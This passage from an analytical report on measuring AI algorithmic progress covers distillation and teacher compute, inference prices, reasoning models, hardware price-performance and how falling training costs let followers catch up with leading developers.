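The latest figures from one such company don't settle this either. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Compute, recipes and data could all have contributed. Training on more code would also lower this loss without necessarily making the model better at other things.

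### Counting the teacher's compute

*OpenDataArena* (2025) compares post-training datasets by using each one to train the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model scored around 35 with math datasets released in 2023 and about 56 with those released in the third quarter of 2025, while coding datasets showed no steady improvement. Since the base model never changed, better data produced the whole gain in math, which the study links to intense work on mathematical reasoning and synthetic data. But better data can take a lot of compute to make, and if a large model wrote the solutions in a dataset, its compute normally isn't counted in the training compute of the small model that learns from them.

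Distillation creates the same problem. In its usual form, a small student model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to every possible next token. This gives the student more information than the single token that actually came next. Ho describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. Counting only the student's training and ignoring the small loss of quality gives a gain of about 33-fold. Including BERT's training raises the total to 103% of the original compute, which eliminates the gain.

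Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, set out the full cost. With the usual rule of two operations per parameter for each token a model reads, it simplifies to

C = 6·N_S·D_S + 2·N_T·D_S + 6·N_T·D_T

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and the teacher, D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T is the number the teacher trained on. The first term is the student's training. The second is the cost of running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the teacher's own training.

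Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 4 billion parameters and trained on 80 billion tokens. Suppose also that, without a teacher, the student would need 400 billion tokens to become equally good. Ordinary training would then take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The gain from distillation depends on what one counts:

| Compute counted | Total FLOP | Gain over ordinary training |
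|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 0.60 × 10²¹ | 4.0 |
| Student's training and running the teacher | 1.40 × 10²¹ | 1.7 |
| Student's training and teacher's training | 2.52 × 10²¹ | 0.95 |
| All three | 3.32 × 10²¹ | 0.72 |

The third row applies when a developer stores the teacher's outputs and uses them for so many students that each student's share of the compute used to produce them is negligible. If ten students share the teacher's training compute but the developer runs the teacher separately for each one, the gain is about 1.5.

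These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches experiments by Busbridge and colleagues on models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. When they counted the compute used to train the teacher, distilling a single student always produced a worse model than ordinary training with the same total compute. Distillation saved compute only when the teacher already existed or had other uses. Even then, ordinary training matched distillation if the student's compute budget was large enough.

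A teacher model with N_T parameters needs at least 2·N_T operations to write each token of synthetic text, and a student with N_S parameters needs 6·N_S to train on it once. Writing the text therefore takes more compute than one pass of training whenever the teacher has more than three times as many parameters as the student. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter student, the writing takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP and the training takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. If the developer throws away nine of every ten tokens, writing each token it keeps takes ten times as much compute. Training several students on the same text spreads the compute for writing it across them.

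Developers now use both methods together. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes four stages of post-training for the largest models in the family. For the smaller ones, the team replaced these stages with distillation, which gave better results and took a tenth of the chip time. That comparison leaves out the chip time used to train the teacher models. To train the teachers, the team also used an earlier Qwen model to screen the practice problems and another to generate several candidate answers to each one.

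This affects published estimates of progress. For example, Mertens and colleagues found a 50-fold fall in compute between Flan-UL2 and Minitron 4B, but Busbridge and colleagues list the Minitron models among those that Nvidia made by distillation. Minitron 4B's recorded 10²¹·⁴ FLOP is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure almost certainly excludes the compute used for its teacher model. Ho and colleagues also caution that compute used for distillation and synthetic data may distort the relation between compute and capability that underlies their yearly rate.

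Leaving out the teacher's training compute is reasonable for some purposes. A company that already has a teacher wants to know how much more compute a student will take. The teacher's training can also be left out of a forecast of how much compute others will need to copy a capability, if they can use the teacher. But an estimate of the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time has to include the teacher's training, because the student could not exist without it.

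### How data and recipes spread

The division between data and recipes also affects who can benefit from progress, because a developer can buy better data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples. Other companies turn real software into practice tasks for AI agents. A rival with enough money can commission similar work without discovering a new algorithm.

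A company can also keep its data private, even if it publishes a model. Only that company then has the resulting efficiency, so a yearly rate for the whole field can be misleading about what everyone else can do.

Keeping training data secret is less effective once a company sells access to its model, because customers can train their own models on its answers and get some of the benefit of the data without seeing it. The company can make this harder by hiding the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which the standard form of distillation needs, but it can't hide the written answers, since those are what it sells.

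A model's answers reveal much less about its training recipe. A solution to a math problem doesn't show which optimizer the developer used or how the learning rate changed. Recipes spread through papers, published code and researchers who change jobs. Other developers who learn a recipe can use it with their own data, although some recipe changes help little without a large training run.

Progress from data could also run into different limits. Patel and Han note that there is only one internet, and people can improve a fixed collection of text only so far. If synthetic data couldn't extend it, the main source of their measured gains would run out. They see no particular reason to expect this, but they didn't test it. Forethought expects progress to slow once data reaches the level of the best human experts, because developers could no longer get better examples by paying people or copying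 existing software. Models would have to produce them, which would take more compute. But Patel and Han also cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different datasets and comparing the results.

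## Inference, reasoning and other gains that training compute misses

Developers usually distill a large model into a small one to get a model that costs less to use. Training compute doesn't capture this benefit. A dense model performs two operations per parameter for each token, so halving its size halves the compute for every later use.

A recipe can therefore score poorly on training compute and still be the better choice. Suppose a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens performs as well as a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion. The smaller one took 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train and the larger one 5.9 × 10²³, so the smaller model's recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of only 0.7. But the smaller model uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP for each token it processes in use, so after 3.6 trillion tokens it has saved as much compute as its extra training took.

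A small model can also make more attempts with the same compute. If a large model solves a problem half the time and a model a quarter of its size solves it 20% of the time, the small model has a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. Someone still has to recognize the right answer, which is easier for code than for an essay. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combined a training budget of 6ND with an inference budget of 2Nk, where k is the number of attempts. On eight simple tasks, the best models under both limits were much smaller, and were trained on far more text, than Hoffmann's team would advise. All 106 models in the study had under a billion parameters, so its advice for large models is an extrapolation.

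### The price of a fixed score

Companies rarely disclose how many operations their models perform to answer a question, but they publish prices. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the price of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used. They then fitted the logarithm of that price as a function of the model's score and the date, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The date term gives the yearly fall in price for a fixed score. Their main sample excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price.

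Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept thinner profit margins, or because the model needs less computation. To remove the effect of margins, the researchers looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep prices near cost. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, they divided by 1.43, their figure for the yearly improvement in hardware price-performance. The table gives the yearly factors by which prices fell, with 90% intervals.

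| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2 (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3 (1.4 to 7.9) |

The remaining factor of about 3 is their estimate of algorithmic progress in inference. It should probably be slightly higher, at about 3.6. Their hardware source found that performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year, which means dividing by 1.3. They treated it as a 30% fall in cost and divided by 1/0.7, or 1.43.

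The correction for profit margins is less certain. By this method, competition lowered prices only 1.2-fold a year on the science questions but 2.5-fold on the mathematics. Closed models may also have improved faster for technical reasons, in which case the method overstates the effect of competition. The results also depend on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, including those that earlier ones had beaten, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper chips alone would explain. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this is because many developers had other goals, such as speed.

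The "algorithmic" remainder includes better data and distillation. Steven Byrnes, who wrote *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks distillation is the main cause, because small models improve whenever their teacher models do. Price data also can't show whether a model needs less arithmetic or a provider gets more arithmetic out of each chip. The agreement between this factor of 3 and the older estimate of threefold a year for training is therefore mostly a coincidence.

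Other methods give much faster declines in cost. Ruiloba Portilla (2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*) drew a line through the cheapest models at each level of a broad benchmark index, and found a median fall of 73-fold a year. The weighted average was 32,000-fold, but it dropped to 27-fold after excluding one level whose line started at a very expensive early reasoning model. These lines have the same weakness as those that Scher drew for training compute.

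*The Price of Progress* reports that the price of using the best available model has meanwhile risen 3- to 18-fold a year. Scores on GPQA-Diamond improved only about half as fast when the price of running the test was held fixed, so some of the apparent progress came from spending more on each answer.

### Compute spent on each answer

Researchers had noticed this trade well before reasoning models. In 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* surveyed methods that developers apply after a model's main training. Most of the compute-equivalent gains were above 5 and many were above 20. The costs varied even more:

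| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training compute | Compute per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: teach a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought: ask it to work step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Verification: choose the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
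| InstructGPT: train on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.31% | Unchanged |

No single multiple of training compute can describe the gain from InstructGPT. Its training taught the model to do what users asked, which extra pre-training does very inefficiently, but added little to what the model knew. Chain of thought gives a ninefold gain if only training compute is counted, but that figure leaves out the tenfold increase in computation that users pay for on every question.

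Reasoning models made this trade routine. OpenAI released the first, o1, in late 2024, after using reinforcement learning to train it to work through problems at length before answering. Ho and Berg's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated the gain as an equivalent increase in training compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, used it to find the compute implied by o1's score, and divided that by the training compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. The gain was about 9-fold on GPQA-Diamond. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, it ranged from 1-fold (no gain) to 100-fold, with a central estimate of 10-fold. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

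The estimate depends on how many tokens the models are allowed to generate. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even in its ordinary mode, and its extended reasoning mode multiplied that by 10 to 20. Ho and Berg compared the two modes and found that training and longer reasoning contributed about equally. On a logarithmic scale, an equal split of a tenfold gain is roughly a factor of 3 from each. Their finding assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was its predecessor with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Ord reanalyzed their data in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* and attributed more of the gain to longer reasoning.

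The gain from reasoning depends as much on the benchmark as on the token budget. With the same large budget, Claude's gain on competition mathematics was four times its gain on GPQA-Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing. A computer can check answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can reward a model for correct ones. Because benchmarks contain many such tasks, a benchmark average probably overstates the gain on everyday work.

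Training and inference compute can partly replace each other, but the rate varies. Ruiloba Portilla compared groups of models whose training compute differed by a factor of ten. To score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, the group with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens and the other needed about 111,000, a factor of 14. (The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the token counts give less than 1.2.) The groups also differ in age and design, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of training compute.

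Two OpenAI models released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, offer a closer comparison. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On another benchmark, tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. How well extra tokens substitute for training can therefore depend on the task.

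### Larger budgets and reinforcement learning

Evaluators often stop models while extra compute would still improve their scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per question instead of about 64,000. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on several benchmarks, though less on others. McFadyen's employer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

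These results make a compute-equivalent gain hard to define. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models outperformed older ones mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably, not because they used fewer tokens on the same tasks. Two generations may perform alike at a small token budget, but at a large one the older model may have stopped improving, so that no number of extra tokens would let it match the newer model.

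Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves, and they are less dependable than those for pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the share of problems a model solves, R, as an S-shaped function of the compute C spent on this stage:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the score rises. Two methods can differ in both how fast they improve and how high their ceiling is, and some that looked better at small budgets turned out worse when the researchers extended the curves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that few researchers have enough compute to reach the ceiling, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute often fits as well. Both fits predicted mathematics scores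 reliably at up to twice the compute used for fitting, but did worse on coding and planning. A twofold extrapolation is very short compared with the five orders of magnitude in the LSTM study.

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he calculates that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. He relies mainly on a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics test, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The training slope is roughly half as steep, so an equal gain requires 100 squared, or 10,000, times more training compute. Ord concludes that further progress of this kind will require ever longer answers,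 which users must pay for each time.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis and that newer training methods can more than double the slope. Its other objection is stronger because it concerns observable costs. To get about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year.

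Token counts are also rising partly because models now do larger tasks. In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that analysts should separate this from using more compute on the same task. Writing a whole program takes more tokens than writing one function, just as it takes a programmer more hours. So a rising cost per task doesn't by itself mean that a model has become less efficient.

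### Savings that leave the FLOP count unchanged

Training can get cheaper even when the arithmetic stays the same. Ignoring staff and other overheads, the cost of a training run is

cost = C / (p · u)

where C is the number of operations, p is the peak number of operations that a dollar buys, and u is utilization, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. Training compute measures only C. FlashAttention, for example, mainly raises u. Sanderson's group measured a gain of about 1 for it because the group counted training steps, yet Byrnes notes that it made some training setups three times as fast.

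Lower precision affects p. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Chip designers had to build the circuits for this, and programmers had to find ways to use less precise numbers without making the model worse. It's arbitrary to call the resulting saving hardware or algorithmic progress, since neither change is much use without the other.

These savings have limits. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a company at 40% has at most a 2.5-fold gain left on the same chips, and no number can take up less than one bit. Byrnes guesses optimization might make a hastily written first version 20 times as efficient, and a version that already has the easiest fixes perhaps 3 times as efficient, but he doesn't believe such gains can keep multiplying year after year. Optimization work does continue, though, because engineers have to tune the software again for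 each new generation of chips.

### Amodei's fourfold rate

Statements from AI companies often combine all of these savings. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes improvements as "compute multipliers" and says that leading companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. Amodei cites a 2020 estimate of algorithmic progress of 1.68 times a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months, and says that it left out efficiency and hardware. He guesses that the rate is now about 4 times a year.

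It isn't clear whether the essay's figure of a 4-fold yearly gain includes better chips. The essay counts running a model more efficiently on its chips as a multiplier, and adds that new generations of chips have the same effect. If the figure covers everything that lowers the cost of training, including a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in chips, then algorithms, data and engineering account for a gain of about 3.1-fold, rather than the full 4-fold if chips are excluded.

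Byrnes thinks Amodei's figure of a fourfold gain per year is far too high for algorithms alone. Amodei had worked on transformers for about seven years, and a fourfold yearly gain over that time compounds to more than 16,000-fold. Even allowing for slower progress at first, Byrnes takes the claim to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have probably brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Better data and methods for handling long texts could add to that, but Byrnes suspects that much of the rest is engineering that Amodei counts twice.

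Suppose a company doubles its chips from 10,000 to 20,000, communication delays cut utilization from 60% to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. The engineers might record a 1.5-fold gain in the larger system's speed. The company now performs only twice as many operations per second as it did with 10,000 chips, but multiplying the growth in chips by the engineers' gain gives a factor of 3. Similarly, if engineers adapt a training program to a new chip's lower precision, the saving may be counted both as better software and as a higher peak speed.

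This is a real danger for forecasters who multiply Amodei's rate by the growth in compute. Amodei's essay instead uses the rate to judge whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model unusually cheaply for its date, and for that purpose every source of savings should count. Amodei's figure was also a guess at the current rate, so compounding it over seven years tests a claim Amodei never made. Byrnes acknowledges this objection but finds such a large rise in the rate implausible.

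Public evidence is consistent with both positions. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a commenter credits the Muon optimizer with a gain of about 2, and reports a gain of over 10 on a commonsense benchmark without distillation or synthetic data. The Muon figure is too high according to careful measurements by Wen's and Qiu's teams, which found a gain of at most 1.4. The benchmark figure compares families of models trained on different data. But Patel and Han's gain of about 15 over six years came only from public methods, and a company's private data and later training stages could add a lot, especially on tasks it has targeted. Amodei's figure is plausible as a yearly fall in the total cost of reaching a fixed level on such tasks, but it has little public support as a rate of improvement in learning algorithms.

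### Abilities and stability

Some of the most useful changes save no training compute. As an early transformer processes a longer text, it has to store more information about earlier tokens, until moving that information takes up nearly all of the chip's time. Multi-query attention reduced the storage but made models somewhat worse, and later designs recovered most of the lost quality. Multi-query attention looks like a step backward if measured only by training compute, but it can make a model practical to use on a long contract when it otherwise wouldn't be. Similarly, training a text-only model on more text doesn't enable it to process photographs.

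Measures of training compute can also miss gains in stability. A sudden jump in the loss can force developers to return to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the work. The same commenter cites MuonClip, a version of Muon that was used to train on 15.5 trillion tokens without such a jump. If a run fails halfway and has to start again, the developer uses the compute of 1.5 runs, but the published figure normally covers only the successful one, so a method that prevents the failure appears to save no compute.

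Evaluators have begun to describe measures with more than one dimension. In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) starts from a curve that relates a model's score to the money, tokens or time it spends on a task. The curve shows the score at a fixed budget, the budget needed for a fixed score, and how much a little more spending would help. If every new model needed the same fraction of the old one's budget at every score, a single efficiency factor would describe the improvement. When new models solve tasks that old ones can't solve at any budget, evaluators need METR's other measures, one of which compares the model's cost with a person's cost for the same result.

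For a training method, such a measure would report how scores on several benchmarks vary with training and inference compute. The training figure would include post-training and any teacher model. The measure would list utilization, numerical precision and price separately, so that readers could tell whether a method uses fewer operations or cheaper ones. McFadyen and colleagues also want evaluators to state how many attempts a model gets and whether it is told which ones failed, since both can change the score. Measuring all this is expensive. In their main experiment, each model had ten runs at every task, each limited to 5 to 30 million tokens.

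## Putting algorithms and chips on one scale

Developers pay for training in dollars, not in FLOP. Pilz and colleagues link the two in a short model. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget of b operations, and training turns those operations into performance p, such as accuracy on a test:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is hardware price-performance and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time, so the same investment yields better performance each year. Pilz and colleagues call the combined function compute investment efficiency.

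A chip that performs twice as many operations per dollar halves the cost of a given result, and so does a training method that needs half as many operations. Someone who sees only the cost and the test score can't tell whether the chip or the method improved. Measuring by cost is therefore convenient for savings that depend on both, such as those from lower numerical precision, because they don't have to be divided between the two.

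If operations per dollar grow by a factor h each year and efficiency by a factor a, a result that costs K₀ today will cost the following after t years:

K(t) = K₀ / (h · a)^t

This version assumes that a is the same for runs of every size, although some methods save more in larger runs. It also covers only the compute for the final run, leaving out salaries, data and failed experiments. Finally, it doesn't reflect that a company can use a better algorithm on chips it already owns, but has to buy or rent better chips to benefit from them.

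### A $100 million result four years later

GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. If operations per dollar rise 1.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency rises 3-fold, the cost of matching a $100 million result falls 3.9-fold a year. After four years, it is 231 times lower, or about $430,000. With better chips alone, it would be about $35 million.

The answer changes enormously with the efficiency rate:

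| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han, public methods in small runs) | 2.04-fold | $5.8 million |
| 3-fold (older central estimate) | 3.9-fold | $430,000 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess for all training) | 13-fold | $3,500 |

The highest cost is about 1,650 times the lowest. A start-up with good funding could afford $5.8 million, and a hobbyist could afford $3,500.

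The hardware rate is much less uncertain than the efficiency rate. An older Epoch AI analysis found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew about 30% a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that performance per dollar for Nvidia's data center chips rose 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 41% for 16-bit arithmetic from 2007 to 2025. A newer Epoch AI estimate, which weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, is 49% a year since 2023. Using 49% instead of 30% lowers the middle result in the table from $430,000 to $250,000, which is a small change compared with the effect of the efficiency rate.

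Hardware gains also come in bursts. In the newer Epoch AI data, performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use purchase prices, and rental prices may move differently. According to GMT8 Press, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, so a new customer got 28% fewer operations per dollar from the same chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models and for open models, and to AI companies with new funding. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports a separate measure, the hourly cloud price, which rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September. For renters, f_h can therefore get worse for months at a time.

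Past falls in training cost give some support to the middle row. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which implies a fall of 3.2-fold a year. Both falls reflect better engineering as well as better chips and algorithms.

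### The falling price of GPT-2

In a more recent case, Karpathy used nanochat, a program for training small language models, to match GPT-2 for $73, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost. Byrnes splits this fall in cost into parts in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The table fits those parts into the model, with their shares measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Cause | Factor | Share of the fall | Part of the model |
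|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% | f_h |
| Engineering | 2.5 | 14% | f_h, if b counts the operations that chips actually perform |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% | f_a |
| Better data | 8 | 33% | f_a |

The split is Byrnes's guess. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, growth of 30% a year for seven years. Byrnes chose the other three factors to be plausible and to make all four multiply to 600, and did not check them in detail. Even the hardware factor may be too low, because chip designers have adapted chips to transformers in ways that peak speed doesn't fully capture.

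Data probably played a large part, as it did in Patel and Han's experiment. Karpathy trained nanochat on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages selected far more carefully than GPT-2's text, and the target was a set of reasoning and knowledge tests.

The total fall is 2.5-fold a year. Learning methods and data together account for a factor of 40, or 1.7-fold a year. This is close to Patel and Han's 1.57, as expected, since both figures describe public methods in small runs. If costs fell 2.5-fold a year, a $100 million result would cost about $2.6 million after four years.

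The $73 cost also depends on chip rental prices. Karpathy used eight H100 chips for three hours, or 24 chip-hours. At $1.70 per chip-hour the run would cost $41, and at $3.28 it would cost $79, with the same chips and algorithm.

### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. Under the access effect, a given level of performance requires less money, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given amount of money buys better performance, so the largest spenders can build more capable models than before.

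They illustrate this with three types of actor:

- Large compute investors spend heavily to advance the frontier.
- Secondary actors, such as companies that add AI to their products, spend a lot but do not try to lead.
- Compute-limited actors include academics, individuals and small volunteer projects.

Each type of actor keeps its budget constant, and all benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. A new capability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. The large investor reaches that level first, then the secondary actor, and finally the individual.

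The cost formula shows how long the others have to wait. If the leader spends i_L and a follower spends i_F, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

ln(i_L / i_F) / ln(h · a) years

Suppose the three budgets are $1 billion, $10 million and $10,000. With chips improving 1.3-fold a year, the waits are:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
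| 1.57-fold | 6.5 years | 16 years |
| 3-fold | 3.4 years | 8.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1.8 years | 4.5 years |

Heim and Pilz call this interval the critical period in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. By the time $10 million buys what used to cost $1 billion, the leader can spend $1 billion to get what would have cost $100 billion at the start, and may already have developed a further capability.

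This advantage is worth less when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly helps. But in direct competition, even a tiny advantage can be very valuable. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a slightly faster program can take profits that slower ones miss.

### When leaders keep the gains

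Pilz and colleagues simplify by assuming equal access to better chips and algorithms, but they relax this assumption later in their paper. The companies that spend the most on compute can also hire many of the best researchers, and they have become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

Some large companies also get cheaper operations by designing their own chips. In the newer Epoch AI data, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e in late 2025 bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, while Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much. Part of this difference is Nvidia's profit margin, because Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer would probably pay more. Google still gets the saving, which a small developer can't get by buying from Nvidia.

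Unequal access to algorithms could matter even more. Suppose a leader's methods improve 3-fold a year, while everyone else can use only public methods, which improve 1.57-fold a year. If both start from the same point, a result that initially costs $100 million will cost the leader $430,000 after four years and everyone else $5.8 million, or 13 times as much.

Mertens and colleagues provide some evidence on how much of the gain is private. In the 50-fold fall in compute between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, differences between the two developers contributed 0.8 in log-odds and shared progress contributed 0.7. Nvidia's advantage over Google therefore mattered about as much as shared progress, but part of that advantage probably comes from the compute of a teacher model, which wasn't counted.

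The evidence is weakest for the leading companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have positive estimated advantages over small developers, but the error margins are wide enough to include zero. The clearest advantages belong to Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese company 01.AI, which had released efficient small models. The study therefore shows that private methods exist, but not that they protect the companies at the frontier.

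Leaders' budgets have also grown. Spending on OpenAI's largest training runs rose about 2.8-fold a year, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4. A follower with a fixed budget therefore has to wait longer to catch up with each new model, because the spending gap is larger each time.

A follower can also get a capability sooner by using a leader's model instead of training its own. The leader might sell access to the model or release its parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2, or a government or criminal group might steal them. The follower then doesn't pay for the training run, so the cost formula is a poor guide to when the capability will spread.

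### The case for convergence

Even if leaders spend exponentially more, their models may not stay far ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on every training run. Both start at the same point and share the same progress, with chips improving 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. If g is the shared yearly gain, 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92, and g_i is the leader's growth in spending, the difference in their losses is

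ΔL = A · C₀^(−α) · [g^(−αt) − (g · g_i)^(−αt)]

A and α come from a scaling law based on work by Hoffmann's team, and α is 0.155. C₀ is the starting compute, about 10²⁰ FLOP.

The leader pulls ahead at first, and the gap peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years. It then shrinks because both models are approaching the same floor. By the tenth year the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much, or about $340 million per run, but the gap is down to 0.09.

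The timing depends on the assumptions. With shared algorithmic progress of 1.57-fold a year, the gap would peak later and higher, reaching 0.29 after 4.9 years. With the flatter scaling law that Kaplan's team found, the peak would come after nine or ten years. But the gap eventually closes in every version, as long as some shared progress continues.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved close to the best models at any price. But large companies make many of these cheap models, so this is weaker evidence about whether small developers can train their own. When the researchers used parameter count as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They consider the data inconclusive.

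A small difference in loss may also hide a large difference in what the models can do. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a paper by some of the same researchers, work out which measures converge. They call a measure of performance P meek if, for any two growth rates b > a > 1,

P(b^t · C₀) − P(a^t · C₀) → 0 as t grows

They call it mighty if the gap persists. Any measure with an upper limit is meek, provided that more compute never lowers it, because both developers eventually approach the limit. A measure without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is extraordinarily slow. (This second result also needs a mild condition on how smoothly the measure grows.)

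The same pair of developers can therefore converge and diverge at once. The Rosetta Stone scale rises with the logarithm of compute, so the leader's advantage on it would grow by about 0.21 units a year. In five years it would equal the distance between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. The length of task that a model can complete grows faster still. If a task of n steps succeeds only when every step does, and each step fails with a small probability ε, the longest task that a model completes with probability q is

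n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

If ε is proportional to the reducible loss, the leader can handle tasks 1.9 times as long when the gap in loss peaks. In the tenth year, when that gap has fallen by more than half, the leader can handle tasks 7.2 times as long.

The small developer also falls further behind in years. It would match the leader's year-5 model in about year 9.7 and the leader's year-10 model in about year 19.

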